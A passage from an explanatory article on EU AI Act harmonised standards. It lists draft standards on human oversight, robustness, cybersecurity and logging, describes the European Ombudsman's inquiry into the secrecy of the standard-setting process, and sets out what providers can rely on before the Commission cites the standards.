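| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Article 14 | Enquiry draft, July 2026; German comments closed 7 October | Not known |
| Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Article 15 | Number and stage unclear | Not known |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | Not known |
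| ISO/IEC 24970 | AI system logging | Supports Article 12 | Final European draft by May 2026 | Not known |
| ISO/IEC DIS 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | None | International draft; German comments closed 16 February 2026 | Not known |

The drafts are not yet fully consistent. The May 2026 risk management draft still refers to Part 1 of the trustworthiness framework by its old title, which includes human oversight, although JTC 21 had moved that subject to Part 3.

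### Criticism of the process

Critics are mainly concerned about lobbying and secrecy, because private bodies are writing rules that will shape how companies apply a law on fundamental rights. In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group objected that the standards bodies do not name the experts involved or publish minutes, and that industry has too much weight among the participants.

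The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. She asked, among other things, whether the Commission had the expertise to review the standards' substance and whether it would replace deficient standards with its own rules.

The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. It is also working to involve civil society more. JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, and the trade union confederation's newsletter reports on the drafting.

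The finding did not settle the complaint about secrecy. Anjinho encouraged the Commission to push the standards bodies towards more transparent procedures and made several suggestions. Two days later, the Ombudsman's office announced this request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The suggestions do not bind the Commission and concern the procedure, not the content of any clause.

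A company that sells runtime monitors would benefit if the clause on cases where real-time intervention is infeasible gave automatic monitors a large role. If outsiders do not know who drafted the clause, they can't tell whether such a company influenced it. The clause could still be right, but the reasons for it would be harder to assess.

The texts can also be hard to access. In March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, the Court of Justice held that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The case concerned finished standards on toys, so it is unclear whether the ruling covers drafts. National bodies sometimes let the public read drafts online. For example, BSI's page for the human oversight draft has a link to read and comment on it. Someone who misses the comment period may have to buy a copy.

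### Until the Commission cites the standards

A provider can rely on EN 18286 for its quality management system, within the limits of the standard's annex. To show compliance with Articles 14 and 15, the provider has to argue from the AI Act itself and support its case with its own tests and technical documentation. It may also be able to use the Cyber Resilience Act for the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

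The drafts can still help a provider find gaps. Using the headings of prEN 18229-3, it could check whether it has set a reaction time, planned for too many alerts, tested for automation bias and confirmed that a recruiter can reverse a rejection. But following a draft creates no presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC warns on its enquiry drafts that they may change without notice and "shall not be referred to as a European Standard". A vendor that advertised its monitor in December 2026 as compliant with "EN 18229-3" would be citing a standard that does not yet exist.

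The lack of cited standards matters most to providers of biometric systems, who need a notified body to assess their systems until there are harmonised standards or common specifications to apply. The provider of the ranking tool can assess its own system either way, but has less official guidance on what to check.

The Commission can issue common specifications if standards are late, fail to follow its request or do too little to protect fundamental rights. According to the recital in Springlex (2024), it should first consider whether a standard's technical complexity explains the delay. Like standards, common specifications would create a presumption of conformity, so a long contract for a monitor should let the provider change the monitor's settings, logs and tests when either is published.
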